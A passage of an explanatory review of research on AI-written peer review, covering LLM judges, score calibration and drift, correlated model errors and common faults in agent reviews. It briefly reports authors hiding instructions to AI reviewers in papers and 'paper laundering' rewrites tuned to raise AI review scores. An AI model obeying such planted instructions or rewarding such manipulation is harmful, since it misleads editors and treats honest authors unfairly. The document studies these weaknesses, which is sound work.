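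However, Rajakumar and colleagues, cited in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), found that human reports on 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. This may not contradict the cardiology result, because an editor can reasonably give high marks to a clear, balanced review even if its points are less detailed and varied.

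### Claude against paid experts

King and Worthington's own study, from October 2026, is the strongest case so far for AI reviews. It includes 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews, collected between 2019 and 2026. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them to a journal. Specialists choose the reviewers, who read the whole manuscript and write at least one and a half to two pages. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

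Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it received the human reviewers' instructions and had no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it received a prompt written for it and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review.

GPT-5.5 then judged the AI and human reviews of each manuscript. It saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). Three former journal editors also judged ten random pairs each, without knowing which reviews were written by AI. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) gives the main results.

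| | AI reviews | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs won, according to GPT-5.5 (2 undecided) | 132 | 0 |
| Pairs won, according to former editors | 26 | 4 |
| Incorrect claims | 57 of 1,039 (5.5%) | 152 of 956 (15.9%) |

King and Worthington report that the AI reviews did better than the human reviews in each of seven areas, including theory, methods and the use of sources.

The editors' verdict is the most valuable part because it doesn't depend on a language model, but it rests on only 30 judgements. If those were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the AI reviews' win rate is about 70% to 95%. The editors also hadn't read the manuscripts, so they could tell whether a review was specific, clear and constructive, but often not whether its main criticism was right.

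The counts of incorrect claims address that gap, and they seem to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose agents were wrong more often than the top-rated human reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than any of those agents, but the two studies also used different standards for judging claims. Kim and colleagues' scientists used their own expertise and rejected a criticism if they had the slightest doubt. King and Worthington counted a claim as incorrect only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. Claims that nobody could verify stayed in the total without counting as errors, so vague claims would lower a reviewer's error rate.

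Judging reviews against the manuscript could also penalize an expert who is right. Suppose the authors write that their survey question measures trust, and a reviewer who knows the literature says it measures something else. The reviewer could be marked wrong because the manuscript contradicts them, even if the manuscript is mistaken. How often this happened is unclear, but the human error rate of 15.9% is close to the 18.2% that Liu and colleagues found in conference reviews using a similar method.

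Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects several other objections. Nearly all of the papers were quantitative, which limits how widely the result applies. A language model generated the seven areas on which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, but this hardly affects the main result, because GPT-5.5 made its overall choice separately. A more serious objection is that the former editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects, which matters for the same reason as their not having read the manuscripts.

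Under the rapidPeer instructions, reviewers should be comprehensive and help the author revise, and should not focus on whether the paper suits a journal. The comparison is therefore a fair test of advice to authors, a task on which a model's thoroughness is a clear advantage. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts the result for this purpose but argues that an accountable person must still decide what to publish. King and Worthington didn't measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers, or what would happen if journals generally switched to AI reviews.

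### How far to trust an LLM judge

GPT-5.5 preferred the human review in none of the 134 pairs, whereas the editors preferred it in 4 of 30. At the editors' rate, the human review would be better in about 18 of the 134 pairs, and still in about seven at the end of the confidence interval most favourable to AI. So GPT-5.5 was probably more one-sided than the editors, although most of its preference for AI reviews may reflect a real difference in quality.

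King and Worthington note that language models can prefer text by other language models, and that a fluent but generic review can get too high an overall quality score, a concern they attribute to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*. They therefore chose a judge from a different company than the reviewer and had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage after the rewriting, and also in comparisons limited to reviews of similar length. Dolan reports that in another check, where GPT-5.5 also had the full manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

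These checks make it unlikely that wording or length explains the result. But GPT-5.5 may still prefer the AI reviews because it and Claude favor similar criticisms, since rewriting a human review changes its style but keeps its choice of criticisms. A useful further check would be to make the AI reviews progressively worse, for example by removing the most important criticism or adding false ones, until GPT-5.5 prefers the human review. If the AI reviews have to become much worse before that happens, GPT-5.5's preference for the originals is weak evidence of their quality.

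Many developers of AI reviewers first test their LLM judge against experts. *ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for a team of agents that studies a paper's field, looks for missing comparisons and questions the paper's claims before writing a review. On 100 papers, the scores of the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a correlation of 0.53 with those of human experts, so they account for about 28% (0.53²) of the variation in the experts' scores. We would need to know how well two experts' scores correlate with each other to say whether that is good.

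Goyal and colleagues also report 88% agreement, with a kappa of 0.76. Together these imply a chance agreement of 50%, as in a balanced choice between two options, so the 88% probably refers to picking the better of two reviews. A judge can do this well even if the scores it gives are imprecise.

The side-by-side tests compared AI systems with one another. If a judge is biased toward AI writing in general, both reviews benefit equally and the bias doesn't show. Good agreement with experts on these pairs is therefore weak evidence that the judge would rate a human review fairly. Comparing people with AI requires validating the judge on pairs of one human and one AI review, including some in which experts prefer the human one.

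Goyal and colleagues' results also allow a rough check for favouritism towards one company's models. ScholarPeer ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its competitors ran on either Claude or Gemini. The table gives the share of comparisons that ScholarPeer won with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge.

| ScholarPeer's competitor | Competitor running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Competitor running on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
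| A single model | 74.1% | 73.0% |
| AI Scientist v2 | 64.7% | 81.3% |
| AgentReview | 56.8% | 80.2% |

The two multi-agent systems did much better when they ran on Claude, the same model as the judge. The judge may have favoured Claude's writing, or Claude may work better in those systems. The first row is evidence against a general bias, since a judge that favoured Claude's text should have favoured it there too.

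When Goyal and colleagues ran ScholarPeer and the competing agents on Claude and used Gemini as the judge, ScholarPeer still won about 79% of comparisons with each of the two multi-agent systems. This supports the claim that ScholarPeer is better than those two systems. It doesn't show whether a judge favours reviews written by its own model, because all the agents ran on the same model. A tester could find out by having both judges score the same mix of reviews from both models.

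Length doesn't seem to explain ScholarPeer's wins. Its reviews averaged 597 words, compared with 788 for human reviews. DeepReviewer-14B, a model trained on reviews, averaged 2,156 words and lost 90.5% of its comparisons with ScholarPeer. Blinded experts who compared ScholarPeer with five competitors, on 20 papers each, also preferred ScholarPeer.

### When authors have to answer every point

Li, who wants human reviews free of AI influence, objects to most of this evidence. He argues that models reason alike and so shouldn't be used to judge one another, that editors who haven't read a paper closely can't assess a review's scientific depth, and that authors and reviewers generally prefer human reviews when asked. His main concern is that no study has tested AI reviews when authors must answer every point, as journals require.

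His first objection is reasonable, but the paper he cites for it, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, supports it only indirectly. In that paper, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another and only 0.15 with human scores. This is evidence that AI reviewers share opinions about papers, but it doesn't show how a model chooses between two reviews.

The second objection applies to King and Worthington's editors, and the pair's other checks only partly answer it. GPT-5.5 had the manuscript in one of those checks, but the first objection applies to that check.

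The third claim is too strong. In Lemberger and colleagues' study, authors preferred the human reviews, but at AAAI-26 the AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria, and their lead was larger among authors than among committee members. Li acknowledges the AAAI-26 ratings but gives more weight to the written complaints about nitpicking, length and poor judgement of the big picture. He also concedes that authors might choose the review that requires less work from them. This can't explain the AAAI-26 result, because many respondents there found the AI reviews too long.

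Li's main concern still applies. AAAI-26 was a real conference, but its authors could choose whether to respond to the AI review. They also received the questionnaire either with a rejection or at the start of the reply period, so most had probably not yet spent any time answering the AI's points. A list of 30 suggestions that looks impressively thorough at first can seem much less so once an author has to reply to each one.

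Some evidence suggests that AI adds to authors' work. *AI-assisted peer review*, a narrative review of studies and policies published between 2020 and March 2026, warns that AI can shift work from reviewers to authors, and that this most affects authors at poorly funded or non-Western institutions. Even in the ICLR 2025 trial, where a model only advised human reviewers, its advice led authors to write slightly longer rebuttals. Li describes a paper he reviewed for which AI had produced more than 30 points.

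Limiting the number of criticisms would reduce this burden. When limited to five criticisms each, three of Kim and colleagues' agents together wrote about half as many as three people did. Biswas and colleagues also consider excessive length easy to fix. But a shorter list makes it more important to pick the right points, and respondents at AAAI-26 complained most about the AI's judgement of what matters.

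A journal could test Li's concern by adding an AI review to a random half of its submissions and requiring authors to answer it in full. It would need to record the hours authors spend replying and have experts compare the revised papers from both groups without knowing which had received an AI review. If the papers with AI reviews improve no more than the others, the time spent on replies was wasted, even if authors rated the reviews highly when they first read them.

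## Scores and accept-or-reject advice

The AAAI-26 system gave no score or recommendation. Many other AI reviewers give both, and an area chair with a large batch of papers may be tempted to rely on them. Scores and recommendations seem easier to test than criticisms because ICLR publishes its reviewers' ratings and its decisions, but a good result on one test can be misleading. An AI reviewer that always rated papers three points above the human average would correlate perfectly with that average, yet it would recommend accepting almost every paper. A reviewer that rated every paper 5 would be perfectly consistent, but its ratings would be useless. So a tester has to check how the ratings rank papers, how well they predict decisions, where they fall on the scale, and whether they change when the model runs again.

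### Telling accepted papers from rejected ones

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* tested three models on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The conference had rejected 100 of them, accepted 100 as posters and accepted 100 as oral presentations, a format given to about 4% of accepted papers. The three groups covered similar topics. Each model rated every paper once, with the decision removed from the PDF and web search switched off. The table gives median ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

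| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Average of the human reviewers | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, by more than chance can explain. None of the models' scores distinguished oral papers from posters, though the average human scores did. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave 16 of the rejected papers a score of 8.

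A difference can be statistically significant and still small. A common measure of its size is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher rating than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The study's test statistics fit a comparison of 150 papers, not 300. If 150 is right, these statistics imply an AUC of about 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.69 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.92 for the human average.

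The human average has two advantages over a model's rating. Area chairs see the human ratings before they decide, so those ratings influence the decisions they are used to predict. An average of several people's ratings is also less noisy than one model's rating, and it can take values like 5.33. A model that mostly chooses between 4, 6 and 8 has few ways to rate an outstanding paper above a good one, so its failure on oral papers may be partly due to the rating form.

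Some decisions may be unpredictable from the paper. *PaperScorer* (2026) presents models trained to predict acceptance from the anonymised text or page images. Leading general-purpose models reliably recognised only the papers with the lowest human ratings, while the trained models did well on both the lowest-rated and highest-rated papers. On papers with middling ratings, every model performed close to chance. The NeurIPS consistency experiments showed that human committees often disagree about borderline papers, so even a much better model might not predict those decisions much more accurately.

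### Ranking papers as well as a third reviewer

Most of these tests use papers with known decisions, which a model may remember. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 decided ICLR 2026 papers. The model named a first author for 27 and was right every time. Guo therefore tested 20 models on ICLR 2027 submissions in November 2026, before the decisions existed.

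ICLR 2027 reviewers rate papers from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Across 36,464 submissions with three reviews, the Spearman correlation between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two was only 0.20, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. An AI reviewer therefore doesn't need to agree very closely with human reviewers to match how well they agree with each other.

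Guo also asked the models for each paper's percentile, the share of all submissions it beats. The table compares a model's percentiles and a third human reviewer's ratings with the average rating of two other human reviewers of the same papers.

| Model | Papers | Correlation of the model | Correlation of the third reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 119 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
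| GPT-6.1 Sol | 119 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

All three models did better than the third reviewer, but with about a hundred papers, the size of the advantage is uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5 it was 0.21 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.42). The models gave percentiles, which are finer than the reviewer's four-point ratings and could have favoured the models, but the advantages stayed about the same when Guo reduced the percentiles to four levels.

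The models' ratings on the official form were much less informative than their percentiles. The 20 models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while people gave a 1 or a 4 in 12 of 72. GPT-6.1 Sol rated 23 of 24 papers a 2, and gave a 1 or a 2 to 16 of 20 papers that had won awards at major conferences. On a set of decided ICLR 2026 papers, its ratings had an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing, but its percentiles reached 0.66. GPT-6 Astra's ratings had an AUC of 0.51 and its percentiles 0.72. Part of the reason the ratings did so poorly is that the models use so little of the scale, so a tester who looked only at ratings would wrongly conclude that the models can't judge papers at all.

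### Generous and harsh models

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. On average, Llama 3.3 rated papers above their average human rating by 1.50 points at ICLR 2023, 1.81 at ICLR 2025 and 2.43 at NeurIPS 2022, all on ten-point scales. GPT-5.4 rated papers about half a point below the human average at both ICLR conferences. Most models also reported more confidence than the human reviewers, including some that gave cautious ratings.

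These averages depend on the mix of papers. Li and colleagues included a far higher share of accepted papers than a conference normally has, and they found that models mainly overrate weak submissions. The generous models would probably look even more generous on an ordinary batch, which has more weak papers. This overrating comes partly from models using a narrow range of scores, because any reviewer who stays near the middle will overrate bad papers and underrate good ones.

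Almost all the models also devoted a smaller share of the weaknesses they listed to clarity than human reviewers did, with GPT-5-mini's share 20 percentage points lower. Several criticised reproducibility more. A badly written paper could therefore get a higher rating from a model than from a person who struggled to read it.

Companies replace their models every few months, so a correction that works for one version, such as subtracting 1.5 points from scores that are always 1.5 points too high, may not fit the next. Guo measured the share of papers that successive versions of Claude Opus, all released in 2026, rated 3 or 4, the accepting half of the scale.

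| Reviewer | Share rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

These figures come from only 22 to 24 papers per model, but the gaps were also large in bigger samples. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, the share rated 3 or 4 was 52 percentage points lower with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6. On 60 submissions, two Gemini versions differed by 53 points. The rankings of papers changed much less between versions. On 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, although the shares rated 3 or 4 were 44 points apart.

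Telling the models in the prompt that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not help. Opus 5.5 stayed at 12%, and Opus 4.6 went up to 92%.

To find the source of the change, Guo removed all scores and recommendations from the two versions' reviews and had each version rate the remaining text. Replacing an Opus 4.6 critique with the Opus 5.5 critique of the same paper lowered the share of 3s and 4s by 35 percentage points, averaged over the two raters. The drop was also 35 points when GPT-6.1 Sol was the rater, and it was still 24 points after the critiques were rewritten to remove evaluative wording but keep the technical content. The likely reason is that Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. The longer lists were not much less accurate. When GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against 30 of the papers, it found support for 83% of those from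 Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. A more thorough reviewer may therefore give the same papers lower scores simply because it finds more to object to.

An accept-or-reject threshold that worked for one version of a model can therefore fail completely for the next. Choosing the top 30% of papers in a model's ranking would be more stable, but this still needs testing against real decisions. Guo registered such tests in advance, and ICLR's decisions are due on 16 December 2026.

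### Rating the same paper ten times

A language model's output is partly random, so it can give the same paper a different score on a second run. Zongrui Yang's team at the University of Auckland measured this with nearly 14,000 reviews of 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026. Each model reviewed every paper ten times under identical conditions. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%.

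The changes were usually small. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers. Requiring ten identical scores is also strict, because a single different score counts as a failure. If GPT-6 Sol never gave a paper more than two different scores, two of its runs picked at random would agree on 76% to 91% of papers. The figure would be 76% if the 43.5% of papers without ten identical scores all had an even split, and 91% if each had only one run that differed from the rest.

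Voss is too harsh in considering a change from 6 to 7 between two readings of the same paper a basic failure in a reviewer. Conferences don't usually ask the same person to review a paper twice, so there is no direct human comparison, but different people disagree by far more than one point. At NeurIPS, about half of the variation in scores came from individual reviewers' opinions. One point still matters for a paper at the acceptance threshold, and an author who could rerun the reviewer until the score went up would have an unfair advantage.

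Other models' scores vary more between runs. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had six models review ten papers ten times each. The standard deviation of a paper's scores was about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. At that level, two runs would often differ by more than a point, enough to reorder many of the papers.

An AI reviewer's scores can be repeatable without being informative, because a reviewer that rates nearly every paper favorably has little room to change its ratings. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) gave six AI reviewers 150 papers, each with a statement that the authors had not used AI. Jev, one of the two most consistent reviewers, changed its rating on a second run for about one paper in twenty. It also rated 99% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, whereas ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its submissions.

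Averaging several runs reduces random variation in the scores but not their bias. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) had GPT-4o mini, a much older model, rate papers repeatedly and counted an average of 6 or more as "accept". Agreement with the real outcomes (kappa) was about 0.05, barely above chance, no matter how many runs were averaged. Averaging could not produce low scores because the model rarely gave them.

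### Similar reviews and reworded papers

The most forceful case against using AI scores is *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper that Baumann, Pei and colleagues presented at ICML 2026. They argue that today's AI systems should not produce reviews at all, because an automated reviewer must preserve the diversity of expert opinion and resist manipulation, and current systems do neither.

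The researchers measured diversity by calculating the text similarity between reviews. They used 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, 21% of which a detector had labelled as fully AI-generated. AI reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. This difference was small, but it was much larger when the researchers generated their own AI reviews of 60 papers.

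| Similarity between reviews of | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Different papers, GPT-5.1 | 0.470 | 0.646 |
| Different papers, Claude | 0.470 | 0.553 |

Some of the similarity comes from stock phrases. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while no phrase of this kind appeared in even 1% of the human reviews. But the effect grew when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions, so it isn't limited to polite openings and summaries. The simulated reviews all came from one prompt, which may have made them more alike than the AI reviews at a real conference, where people use different prompts. The review form can also increase overlap. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), which tracks how far reviews overlap from year to year, found that ICLR's form did so in 2023.

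Baumann and colleagues tested whether AI review scores can be manipulated. They had a language model rewrite each paper using its source and an AI review of it, without human supervision or new experiments. They call this "paper laundering", and it costs about $0.25 per paper. They tried four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models on the 60 papers, and the average score rose by 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The increase was statistically significant in nearly all of the 24 combinations.

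A gain of 0.45 is about as large as the random variation between runs of a fairly steady model. An author would barely notice it on one paper, but it is an advantage that anybody can buy, and it would move some papers over the threshold. (The average includes one prompt that told the rewriting model to manipulate the reviewer, so it doesn't measure honest rewording alone.)

Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more cautious words like "typically" and more emphatic ones like "robust". Some rewrites also made the science worse by adding interpretations that the experiments didn't support, but the average score still went up. The rewritten papers also became more similar, with the average similarity of their openings rising from 0.497 to 0.529. The paper bases this on 6,903 pairs from 60 papers, but 60 papers make only 1,770 pairs. It takes 118 texts to make 6,903 pairs, so the comparison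 may have included two versions of most papers.

The rewritten papers may have been clearer and deserved their higher scores. Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make a paper easier to read, but argue that this process optimises it for the AI reviewer's preferences. Having human reviewers score both versions would help settle the matter. If their scores also rose by 0.45, the AI reviewers' higher scores would merely reflect better writing.

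Authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which can raise scores substantially and which most conferences forbid.

Baumann and colleagues then tested how well each kind of score predicts acceptance. On 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI-generated review, the average human score had an AUC of 0.822 and the average AI score had an AUC of 0.710. Part of this gap probably arises because the human average usually combined more reviews, since ICLR papers had about four reviews each and only a fifth of all reviews were AI-generated. The conference's own reviewers submitted the AI-generated reviews, and they may have had a model write the text but chosen the score themselves. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well a model's own scores would predict acceptance.

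### Why eight models are worth about three people

The best reply to Baumann and colleagues is that they hold AI reviewers to a standard that people don't meet. Their simulated AI scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with human scores, but one human reviewer's correlation with two others at ICLR 2027 was 0.20. With 60 papers, the 95% confidence interval for the AI correlation also runs from about −0.1 to 0.4. In Guo's test, newer models ranked papers at least as well as a third person did. Similarity among AI reviews does little harm if a conference adds one AI review to several human ones, as AAAI-26 did. Authors can inflate AI scores, but that is no reason to discard AI criticisms, which King and Worthington found to be better than those of paid experts.

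Baumann and colleagues argue that an AI reviewer could be as good as an individual person and still be a poor replacement for a whole panel. Different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when an area chair combines their reviews. Models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, and a rewritten paper that fools one model may fool them all.

A larger study supports this answer. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (December 2026), Wei, Mueller and colleagues had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as those reviewers agreed with each other. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' errors were two to four times as correlated as people's, and even their combined reviews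 missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised.

A simple calculation shows that adding more AI reviewers helps little because their errors are correlated. Suppose each reviewer's score is the paper's quality plus an error, everyone's errors are equally large, and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of k reviewers is then as accurate as the average of k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ) reviewers whose errors are unrelated. If ρ is between 0.24 and 0.33, eight AI models are as accurate as 2.4 to 3.0 such reviewers, and even an unlimited number of models would be no more accurate than 1/ρ, or about three to four people. The true limit is a little different because people's errors are correlated too, though less so.

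When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to people's ratings. The shared errors also persisted through the rebuttal and the final decision. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None of them both made the models' judgements independent and improved the panel's scores.

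The study also had nine models act as area chair. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes one paper that the conference had rejected. All nine models recommended accepting it after reading AI reviews, but most recommended rejection when they read the original human reviews instead. Across the submissions tested, all nine contradicted the real decision in 11.2% of cases with AI reviews and in 5.8% with human reviews.

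The comparison favours the human reviews because the real area chairs had read them before deciding. Some of the 11.2% may therefore be papers that the conference misjudged. Either way, an organiser who saw nine models agree might wrongly treat the case as settled, even though the models all started from the same AI reviews and probably shared many of their faults.

### When a model wrote the paper

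Agents4Science, a conference for research by AI systems, used AI to write both the papers and the reviews, while the nine-model experiment used it only for the reviews. Three AI reviewers rated the conference's 315 submissions on a six-point scale, and people also reviewed 79 of them. *Research Analysis*, a web page about the results, reports that the AI reviewers' ratings of a paper differed by 2.4 points on average, and by at least 3 points for 49% of papers. One reviewer called a paper "fundamentally flawed", while another praised the same paper's "outstanding quality".

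This can be true even if AI reviewers think alike. Baumann and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.48 between the scores of AI reviewers at the same conference, well above what Guo found for human reviewers at ICLR. One AI reviewer may be much harsher than another while roughly agreeing with it on which papers are better. An author's chances would then depend heavily on which model reviewed the paper.

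A model might also give higher scores to papers written by a model like itself. In the rewriting experiment, GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which Baumann and colleagues consider consistent with such a bias. But both rewriting models were versions of GPT, so the GPT reviewers may raise their scores more for any rewrite, whichever model wrote it. Having Claude rewrite the papers as well would separate the two explanations. If each company's reviewer raised its scores most for rewrites by that company's model, that would be good evidence of bias.

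Human reviewers also struggle with AI-written text. Voss reports that GPTZero, a company that detects AI writing, found more than 50 invented claims that several human reviewers had missed in ICLR 2026 submissions. A high score for a fluent paper, whether from a human or an agent, is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked its claims.

Reviewers can use a checklist of specific requirements instead of an overall score. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, uses models to grade the agents' work against such a checklist, and a submission passes only if it meets every relevant requirement. This shows why a submission failed, but it can make the verdict unstable. If a submission has passed ten requirements and each has a 97% chance of passing again, the whole submission has a 74% chance of passing a second time. *Into the Unknown* therefore had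 GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade 52 submissions four times, and compared both the overall grades and the results on individual requirements before choosing a default judge.

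## Recurring faults in agent-written reviews

Comments from people who have read AI reviews closely are more useful than an AI reviewer's scores and error rates for showing an author which criticisms to doubt. In Kim and colleagues' study, the scientists could add remarks to their ratings, and 260 of these remarks described a concrete weakness of the AI reviews. The researchers sorted these 260 by hand into 16 categories, which fall into five broader groups.

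| Kind of fault | Comments | Categories and number of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sense of proportion | 131 | Ignoring the field's norms (54), excessive or out-of-scope demands (46), trivial points (16), inflating small mismatches between code and text (9), criticising limitations the authors had already stated (6) |
| Misreading the material | 55 | Calling something missing that the paper contains (37), misreading a figure (6), wrong or invented quotations (5), overlooking the supplement (3), ignoring earlier work the authors cite (2), misreading a table (1), reading only the text and not the figures (1) |
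| Poor form | 52 | Three agents repeating one another (28), vague, wordy or without a recommendation (24) |
| Confusing technical terms | 13 | One category |
| Citing evidence from after the paper was written | 9 | One category |

These are counts of remarks, not error rates. The scientists gave 1,377 ratings of AI criticisms (some criticisms had two raters) but commented only when they wanted to, so faults that annoyed them are probably overrepresented. The counts also cover only remarks about AI reviews, so they can't establish Kim and colleagues' claim that humans do not share the 16 weaknesses.

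Kim and colleagues attribute most of the incorrect criticisms to three weaknesses: limited knowledge of a subfield's conventions, losing track of material across long papers and supplements, and exaggerating minor issues. In their detailed examples, however, only losing track of material regularly makes a criticism false. Criticisms that show either of the other weaknesses are usually correct but too severe.

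Biswas and colleagues found similar complaints in the 320 written comments from AAAI-26. GPT-5.4 drew up a list of themes and matched the comments to it. The five most frequent complaints were weak judgement of novelty and importance, nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings, and shallow knowledge of the field. Kim and colleagues' agents opened files and ran searches on their own, while the AAAI-26 system received the whole paper and worked through fixed stages, so the faults don't seem to come from one particular design.

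### Ignoring what a field considers normal

GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out the fitted parameters and the statistical model that an outsider would need to reproduce the result. A specialist replied that CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps this material internal and that nobody expects authors to publish it. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to global projections of species loss because the main variables in the underlying models explained only 5% to 36% of the variation. An ecologist answered that 36% is impressive and that the AI did not understand how hard ecology is.

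These replies don't always settle the matter. The ecologist defended the 36% but not the 5%, and the paper had acknowledged that its models did not fully meet the statistical assumptions. Another scientist conceded that a practice one agent had criticised was "unfortunately, still common" in physics. An outsider can be right to object to a norm, though a single research team can rarely do much about it.

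The agents' knowledge of a field is patchy. The scientists praised 27 criticisms for catching something specific to a subfield. For example, GPT-5.2 pointed out that a chemistry paper claimed "stereo-controlled" reactions without reporting the proportions of the mirror-image and other spatial forms of its products. None of the human reviewers had mentioned this. But Gemini 3.0 Pro misread the word "universal" in a paper on bacterial communities as a claim that the result holds everywhere. The paper used the word as physicists do, to mean that its data fell on a single curve after rescaling.

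A likely reason for this pattern is that papers explain their technical content but seldom their field's customs, which readers already know. The instructions may also have contributed, since every agent had to apply the same six *Nature* criteria to every paper. One scientist suspected this was why an agent had demanded more statistical rigour than machine learning researchers usually expect.

A reader can spot this fault by asking whether the same objection would apply to nearly every paper in the subfield. One scientist said this was true of a criticism that a study of local health effects used coarse climate models. Checking a few recent papers in the same journal is often enough to tell.

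The CMU Paper Reviewer, the study's public tool, lets authors dispute a criticism, which the AI then defends or withdraws. That could help with unwritten norms, but an author might also persuade the AI to withdraw a valid criticism. Kim and colleagues haven't measured how often either happens.

### Treating small problems as serious ones

Many of the criticisms that the scientists found too harsh were accurate. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of psychiatric and neurological disorders used gene expression data from healthy brains. A scientist agreed but noted that the authors could not realistically change their data. A human reviewer would more likely have asked them to state this as a limitation. In a plasma physics paper, GPT-5.2 wrote a long criticism of what turned out to be a typo in a figure caption, where 1000 should have been 100.

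Agents that read a paper's code can also overstate small mismatches between the code and the text. These mismatches often arise as authors revise a paper, and they may not affect the results. One scientist thought an agent had twice mistaken what could be a simple unit error in the code for something more serious.

AI reviewers seem to ask for more work than human reviewers do. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* compares human reviews of 50 ICLR 2026 submissions and 31 *Nature Communications* papers with reviews by GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, using the pre-review manuscripts. The human reviewers recommended an action for 69% of the weaknesses they raised, and the models for 97% to 100%. The models also asked for new experiments or analyses more often than the human reviewers, who more often asked for clarifications or changes to the text.

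GPT-5 raised a larger share of human reviewers' serious concerns than of their minor ones: 46% of those the study classed as essential, 34% of those it classed as recommended and 12% of the minor ones. But GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 separate points, compared with 11 in a human review, so an author has to find the essential ones among many others.

Human reviewers raise many minor points too, and in Kim and colleagues' ratings, correct but minor criticisms made up a larger share of the top-rated human's list than of GPT-5.2's. An agent's minor point can be harder to recognise because it may come with quotations, a page of argument and a label such as "validity". The prompt told the agents to leave out minor issues and to assign each criticism to one of the journal's criteria. This may have encouraged them to make small points sound important, though nobody has tested it.

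The best way to tell whether a criticism matters is to ask which result would change if it were right. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized an air pollution study for treating the toxicity of emissions from cement plants differently from that of other sources. A scientist pointed out that cement contributed so little to the total that even a large error would not affect the conclusions. An agent that can run code could have calculated this before raising the point.

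Limiting the number of criticisms also helps, but it has a drawback. Kim and colleagues compared their tool with OpenAIReview, another public reviewing tool, running both on Claude Opus 4.7.

| Tool | Criticisms per paper | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer, at most five criticisms | 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% |
| OpenAIReview, no limit | 18.6 | 57.6% | 41.0% |

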